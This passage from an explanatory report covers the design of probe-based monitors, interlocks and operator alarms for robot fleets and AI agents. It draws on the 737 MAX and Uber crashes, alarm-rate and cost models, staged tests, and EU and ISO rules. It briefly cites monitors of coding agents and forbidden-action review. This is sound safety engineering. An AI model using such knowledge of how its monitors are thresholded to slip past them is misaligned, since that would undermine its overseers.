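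Investigators disagreed about how far the Ethiopian crew's actions contributed to the crash. AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023) reports that Ethiopian investigators blamed only Boeing, and that French and US investigators criticised the investigation. The NTSB (2022) published its own comments after Ethiopia left them out of the final report, and the NTSB (2023) repeated that the Ethiopian investigators had paid too little attention to human performance. Even if the crew made mistakes, a single bad sensor meant they had to respond correctly and quickly to survive.

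### How Boeing limited MCAS

The FAA grounded the 737 MAX on 13 March 2019 and approved its return in November 2020. It required that safe flight after a stabilizer failure should no longer depend on how quickly the crew carried out a procedure. Boeing made these changes:

| Original design | Redesign |
|---|---|
| MCAS used one sensor | MCAS compares both, and switches off for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time |
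| MCAS could activate again after the pilots used the trim switches | MCAS activates only once until the angle of attack has fallen well below the threshold |
| Repeated activations could add up without an effective limit | MCAS stops while the pilots can still hold the aircraft level with the control column alone |
| Many aircraft didn't show AOA DISAGREE | Every aircraft shows it |

Boeing chose 5.5 degrees to allow for the sensors' normal inaccuracy and differences in airflow between the two sides of the nose. A smaller limit would have switched MCAS off unnecessarily, and a larger one would have let more sensor errors through. When the comparison switches MCAS off, a light labelled SPEED TRIM FAIL comes on, but the crew doesn't have to act immediately.

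The redesigned MCAS can still run on one sensor if the electronics detect a broken circuit in the other. A second fault could then cause a false activation, but the limit of one activation would prevent the repeated activations that occurred on flight 610.

Boeing also had the two flight control computers check each other's stabilizer commands. Both computers use the same sensor data for this check, so it can catch a faulty computer but not a wrong reading. Running two copies of a probe on the same activations would have the same weakness.

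### Opposite errors need different protection

Uber's software failed to respond in time to a real object, while MCAS activated repeatedly because of a false sensor reading. Requiring a second sensor to agree would have prevented those MCAS activations, but a similar rule could have made Uber's car even slower to brake.

Suppose two detectors each catch 90% of dangerous cases and raise false alarms on 5% of harmless ones, and their errors are independent.

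| Rule for automatic action | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| One detector alone | 90% | 5% |
| Both must agree | 81% | 0.25% |
| Either is enough | 99% | 9.75% |

The better rule depends on what happens if the system does nothing. A 737 MAX can fly normally without MCAS, which matters only in unusual manoeuvres, so switching MCAS off is a safe response when the sensors disagree. A car heading towards an unidentified object has no safe default. It could respond in stages, for example by slowing gently when one detector detects a hazard and braking hard when both do.

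### Questions to ask about a probe interlock

A team that wants a probe to stop a robot or agent should first ask what could independently confirm the probe's score, such as a force sensor in the robot's wrist. The team also has to decide which action, if any, the system may take before confirmation arrives. Uber's software waited without giving a warning or slowing the car.

Each stage of the task then needs a safe state, because pausing is not always safe. A robot arm that pauses while pressing on a person's hand could keep pressing, and an agent that stops halfway through a database update could leave the data damaged. The interlock therefore needs the stage of the task as an input, as well as the probe's score.

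The limit on the interlock's authority should cover all its activations combined. Suppose an arm backs away by 2 cm whenever the score is high. If the score wrongly stays high and the interlock repeats the movement 20 times, the arm will travel 40 cm, perhaps into something behind it. Like the revised MCAS, the interlock could act once and then wait until the score has clearly fallen before acting again. It should not reset merely because the operator has corrected the robot.

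Operators also need to know at once what the interlock did and which reading triggered it. From a message such as "Arm stopped: probe score high, wrist sensor normal", they can see where to look. One such message should replace the separate alarms from every program that the stop affects.

Finally, the operator needs an override that leaves the recovery controls working. The cutout switches on the 737 MAX did not meet this requirement because they disabled the pilots' electric trim along with MCAS. A robot's override should stop the probe from moving the arm but still let the operator move it. The team should test the override with operators who don't know what fault to expect, and with all the alarms the fault would cause.

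### When nobody is in the driver's seat

A driverless car can't rely on someone on board to take over, so its designers must give it a safe state it can reach by itself. US federal guidance calls this a minimal risk condition. A 2018 Arizona order, quoted by the NTSB, defines it as a reasonably safe state, such as a complete stop, that the car reaches when a failure leaves its system unable to do all of the driving.

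That definition would not have helped in Tempe, because Uber's system reported no failure. All its sensors were working, and the sign of trouble was that the software kept changing its classification of an object near the car's lane. A driverless fleet therefore also needs a rule for uncertain situations, such as slowing down when an object's classification or predicted path keeps changing.

Slowing or stopping early would also give remote staff time to help. An employee looking at the camera images could tell a stationary car whether the object ahead is a plastic bag or a person, and whether it is safe to drive around it. But remote staff couldn't reliably prevent a collision 1.2 seconds away, since even an operator in the driver's seat had needed three seconds to respond to an alert. The car therefore has to brake by itself and call for help once it has slowed or stopped.

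## Designing the warning for a robot fleet: a worked example

A stationary driverless car can wait for remote staff only if they aren't already busy with other cars. The same limit applies to an operator who supervises a fleet of robot arms. The figures in this example are invented but plausible. One operator supervises 20 arms that pack glassware, and each arm does 30 tasks an hour. Two per cent of the tasks fail. A probe on each arm detects 80% of the failures and raises a false alarm on 5% of the other tasks.

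| | Tasks per hour | Alarms per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that fail | 12 | 9.6 |
| Tasks that succeed | 588 | 29.4 |
| Total | 600 | 39 |

Only about a quarter of the alarms are true. If each alarm takes 90 seconds to check and resolve, the operator spends more than 58 minutes of every hour on them, and a new alarm nearly always has to wait behind an earlier one.

The refinery standards give 12 alarms an hour as the manageable maximum. True alarms already account for 9.6 of these, which leaves room for 2.4 false ones:

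highest false alarm rate = 2.4 / 588 ≈ 0.4%

This fleet can't meet the usual target of six alarms an hour, because the true alarms alone exceed it. To meet it, the company would have to give the operator fewer arms, make the arms fail less often, or let the arms handle some failures themselves.

A false alarm rate of 0.4% is also hard to certify. The team needs at least 748 harmless tasks, by the same formula that gave 59 for a 5% limit. The fleet completes that many in under an hour and a half, but tasks from one afternoon share the same lighting and batch of glasses, so they are not independent. The team should collect them over several weeks.

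The probe assumed in this example is better than those in the robot studies. At the rates that Podolinsky and colleagues' stricter method reached on familiar tasks, this fleet would produce about 66 alarms an hour, seven of them true.

### Adding a second check

A second check that runs only on the tasks the probe flags can be slower and use more computing. It could be a vision model that compares the camera image with how the step should look. Suppose it dismisses 90% of the false alarms and keeps 90% of the true ones.

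| | Probe alone | Probe and second check |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms per hour | 9.6 | 8.6 |
| False alarms per hour | 29.4 | 2.9 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 25% | 75% |
| Failures with no alarm, per hour | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| Operator's time on alarms, per hour | 58 min | 17 min |

The fleet now stays just under 12 alarms an hour, but the probe misses one more failure. If the limit were six an hour, the operator could supervise about ten arms.

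The result depends heavily on the assumption that the second check clears 90% of false alarms. In Claude Code, the second stage cleared about 95% of the first stage's false alarms, so 90% isn't unrealistic, but that stage reads text, while the robots' second check uses a vision model. If a strange reflection on the glass misleads both the probe and the vision model, the second check will clear far fewer false alarms. At 50%, the operator would still get 23 alarms an hour. The team needs to measure this percentage on tasks that the probe has flagged, because the vision model could be much more accurate on ordinary tasks.

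The arm can pause while the check runs. If each check takes three seconds, 39 pauses an hour add up to about two minutes of lost robot time across the whole fleet.

### When an interlock is cheaper than a person

Once an alarm has sounded, either the operator decides whether to stop the arm or an interlock stops it every time. The comparison below is a simple model made up for this example, not a published result. It uses six quantities:

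- p is the chance that the alarm is true.
- L is the loss if nobody acts, over and above the cost of a stop.
- S is the cost of a needless stop.
- r is the chance that the operator responds correctly and in time to a true alarm.
- f is the chance that the operator stops a harmless task.
- c is the cost of the operator's review.

If a stop always prevents the loss, the average extra costs per alarm are:

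interlock: (1 − p)S

person: p(1 − r)L + (1 − p)fS + c

The interlock is therefore cheaper when

(1 − p)(1 − f)S < p(1 − r)L + c

The left side is the cost of the needless stops a person would have avoided. The right side is the cost of the failures a person would have let through, plus the time spent on review.

Suppose a needless stop wastes 2 minutes, a failure wastes 10 minutes more than a stop, a review takes half a minute, and the operator wrongly stops 10% of harmless tasks.

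| Alarms that are true | Operator responds in time | Interlock | Person | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 60% | 1.5 min | 1.65 min | Interlock, barely |
| 25% | 95% | 1.5 min | 0.78 min | Person |
| 75% | 60% | 0.5 min | 3.55 min | Interlock |
| 75% | 95% | 0.5 min | 0.93 min | Interlock |

If the operator responds in time to 60% of true alarms, the interlock becomes cheaper than relying on the operator once more than about 22% of alarms are true. That threshold rises to 57% if the operator responds in time to 95% of true alarms. A second check raises the share of alarms that are true, so it strengthens the case for automatic action as well as making the alarms easier for a person to tolerate.

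The difference in the first row is too small to rely on. If a failure took up 8 minutes instead of 10, the person would be the better choice. The result of Turan's simulation of coding agents also depended on this kind of assumption. Turan counted letting a forbidden action through as 50 times as bad as a false alarm, and at that ratio the policy with the lowest total penalty was to refer almost everything to the reviewer. Turan notes that a less extreme ratio would change this. A team should try a range of values for L before settling on a design.

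The operator's reliability, r, isn't fixed either, since someone with 39 alarms an hour would tire and be late for most of them. The team should measure r at the alarm rate it expects in use. The model also adds up minutes, which makes sense for broken glasses and delays but not for injuries, because no amount of saved packing time makes up for an injury.

### A robot that is dangerous to stop

Now suppose one arm pours hot syrup, and freezing halfway through a pour causes a spill that takes 60 minutes to clean up. An unattended failure loses 70 minutes. If a quarter of alarms are true and the operator responds in time to 60% of them, the average extra time lost per alarm is 45 minutes with the interlock and 6 minutes with the operator.

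The comparison changes if the arm has a better automatic response. Suppose it can tip the jug upright and then hold still, losing only 3 minutes. L is now 67 minutes, the extra time lost if the task fails. The interlock's extra lost time falls to about 2.3 minutes, compared with 7.4 for a person who can order the same movement but often does so too late. Finding a safe movement for each stage of the task therefore matters more here than improving the probe. The movement needs a limit on how often it can repeat, which the 737 MAX's software lacked.

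### How much time the operator has

An alarm is useful to a person only if

lead time > waiting time + time to notice + time to understand + time to act

Suppose the operator takes 4 seconds to notice the alarm, 8 to understand the camera view and 3 to press a button, for a total of 15 seconds. The team checks 200 recorded failures that the probe detected and finds that only 50 of the warnings came more than 15 seconds before the failure. Without a pause, r can't exceed 25%. With the second check in place, the operator is still busy with another alarm 29% of the time. If the operator responds too late to the warnings that arrive during that time, that maximum falls to about 18%.

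The 60% in the cost comparison was therefore optimistic for an arm that keeps moving. If the arm pauses safely as soon as its score passes the threshold, the warning needs to come only a moment before the failure, and the remaining drawback is the time the arm sits idle.

### Which signal goes where

For the glass-packing arms, the signals could go to these places:

| Signal | Form | Reason |
|---|---|---|
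| High score that the second check clears | Log | The operator has nothing to do, but the team needs the record to recalibrate |
| Share of high scores per arm over the past hour, in three levels | Graded display | A worn gripper develops slowly, and the operator can inspect the arm between other jobs |
| Probe score above the threshold | Interlock: one pause in a safe position | The arm may fail within seconds, and a short pause costs little |
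| Second check agrees with the probe | Alarm | Someone has to choose between putting the glass down, continuing and taking control |
| Several arms pause within a minute | One alarm for the group | The cause is probably shared, such as a failed light |
| Probe stops producing scores | Alarm, and the arm finishes in a safe position | Silence would otherwise look like normal work |
| Person too close, or excessive force | Interlock on separate safety sensors | A probe is too unreliable to protect people |

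The raw score appears nowhere on the operator's main screen. A technician who investigates a faulty arm can find it in the log.

### One complete alarm message

If the probe and the camera check both indicate a problem while arm 14 is lifting a glass, the operator could get this message:

> **Arm 14 has paused. The glass may be slipping.**
>
> **Evidence:** The failure probe passed its threshold at 10:42:07, during the lift. The camera shows the glass tilted by about 15 degrees. The wrist sensor shows a normal load. Of the last 40 alarms like this, 30 were real.
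>
> **Action:** Look at the live view. If the glass is loose, press "Lower to tray". If you can see that the grip is firm, press "Continue". Otherwise press "Take control".
>
> **Deadline:** If nobody has chosen by 10:44:07, the arm will lower the glass to the tray and wait.

The message gives the record of past alarms instead of the raw score, which is easy to misread. It describes the tilt in the camera image and leaves out the probe's unreliable classification of the failure. It also includes the wrist sensor's normal reading, although this is evidence against the alarm. An operator who later finds out that the system left out contrary evidence will trust the next message less.

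The operator must see a firm grip before choosing "Continue", so a plausible harmless explanation, like the one at Marshall, is not enough. The deadline should be based on how long the arm can safely hold a glass, and the team must check that the tray is clear before allowing the automatic lowering.

### Tests before the alarms go live

In the first test, silent running, the probe scores real tasks, but nobody sees an alarm and no arm pauses. Gao recommends fixing eight things beforehand: the event to predict, the information a rival monitor may use, what counts as a separate case, when the probe reads the activations, the unit for counting alarms, the rival monitor itself, the calibration data and the costs. For the fleet, the event might be "the glass leaves the gripper before it reaches the box", and the unit might be one packing task.

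Silent running has to last long enough to estimate the probe's detection rate. If the rate is about 80%, the team needs roughly 250 failures to estimate it to within five percentage points, and this fleet produces that many in about 21 hours. The team needs more failures if many of them involve the same awkward glass. Someone also has to inspect finished boxes for failures that the probe missed, or the team will overestimate the detection rate.

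Silent running doesn't test the operator, so the second test uses staged alarms. The team plays recorded failures on the screen of an arm that is actually paused in a safe position, at unannounced times both early and late in shifts. The team also plays recordings of harmless cases, because failures alone can measure r but not f. If operators respond correctly and in time to 54 of 60 staged failures, the estimate of r is 90%, but the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 80 to 95%. The team should tell operators that staged alarms occur and should not punish wrong answers, or operators may start to guess which alarms are tests.

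Once the alarms are in use, the system should record what each message showed, what the operator chose, how long the choice took and what happened to the glass. Each week, someone who did not handle the alarms should review a sample of those where the operator chose "Continue".

After every update to the arms' model, the team resets the threshold using stored successful runs, then repeats the silent running with the updated arms. The company could keep using the old model until both steps are done.

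### What European law and the robot standard require

A company that sells such a fleet in Europe has to look at several texts with different dates.

| Text | Date | Relevance to the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218:2025 | Part 1 published 5 February 2025 | Safety standard for industrial robots |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027 | Binding safety rules for the robots |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses in its Annex III | Applies from 2 December 2027 | Not aimed at robots as machines |
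| AI requirements to be added to the Machinery Regulation | Must apply by 2 August 2028 | Will bring in the AI Act's oversight rules |

Article 14 of the AI Act covers human oversight, and the European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text in force since July 2026. Developers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, override it, and stop it "in a safe state". A pause button that leaves hot syrup pouring would not meet the last requirement.

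Article 14 of the AI Act will not apply to robots directly. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery out of the part of the Act where the full high-risk rules apply. The Commission must instead write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, a guide to the change, describes the protection as "relocated". Until the Commission adopts those requirements, Article 14 is the best available indication of what they will contain.

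The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk AI will cover a probe in a robot if the probe is a "safety component" that counts as high-risk. Under the new definition, a safety component is one that is meant to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or whose failure would endanger them. A probe that only saves packing time would probably not meet this definition, but one that keeps glass from falling on a worker would, even if the company described it as a convenience. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) implies that the company's description would not be decisive for AI systems in general.

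The European Union's Machinery Regulation has rules relevant to the warning. Designers must avoid monitoring that requires long concentration, which is a reason not to show the operator 20 gauges. Information must not overload the operator. Warnings must be unambiguous, and the operator must be able to check at any time that they work, so the probe alarm needs a test button. An emergency stop may only back up other safeguards, so a company can't rely on the operator's reaction to a probe alarm as the main protection.

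Other provisions affect the interlock. The robot must not drop anything it is holding when it stops, and an emergency stop may trigger protective movements where necessary, such as tipping the jug upright. If the arm pauses with its motors powered, the control system must keep checking that it stays still. The arm may restart automatically after the second check clears it, if this creates no hazard. Neither operators nor the robot's learning may change safety settings in a way that could cause danger. An operator therefore can't simply raise the interlock's threshold to reduce false alarms, and recalibration after an update has to go through the manufacturer's risk assessment.

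Software that performs a safety function in a robot with some autonomy must record data on its safety decisions and keep them for a year. The fleet's response records could be stored with this data. Safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning must also go through a stricter approval procedure. It is unclear whether that phrase covers a probe whose weights stay fixed after training, so the manufacturer should settle this early.

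If the robots drive around a warehouse by themselves, the rules for remote supervisors are stricter. A supervisor may only start the robot, stop it or send it to a safe position, and only while able to see it and its surroundings, directly or on camera. The "Take control" button would then need a separate remote-control mode. The robot must alert the supervisor to dangerous situations that are "present or impending". A probe could help with this, but the robot's control system must still perform the safety functions by itself.

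ISO 10218 has two parts. The first covers the robot itself, and BSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025* (2025) lists it as current. The second covers how companies install, run and maintain robots in a workplace, according to Standards New Zealand's *ISO 10218-2:2025* (2025). ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025* says the standard does not cover robots for surgery, healthcare or consumer services, although designers can borrow its principles.

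The standard requires an emergency stop and a protective stop, which is triggered by safety devices such as a laser scanner, according to the machine-safety firm IBF Solutions. Each stop has a default level of reliability, and a designer who wants to deviate from it must carry out a fuller risk assessment. According to *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* by KEBA, a maker of robot controls, one option for meeting the higher of the two levels is to keep the rate of dangerous faults below 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ an hour, or about one in 260 years of continuous operation.

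That figure is for faults in the safety equipment, so it isn't directly comparable with a probe's misses. But the probes in this fleet would miss 2.4 failures an hour even when working as designed. The mandatory stops should therefore use separate safety sensors, and the probe can only add pauses and alarms to those stops.

A design that meets all these rules could still overload its operator, because none of them limits the number of alarms an hour. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act, by focusing on the companies that develop AI systems, doesn't adequately address design and working conditions as causes of over-reliance. One of those conditions is the number of arms per operator, which the company that runs the fleet usually decides.
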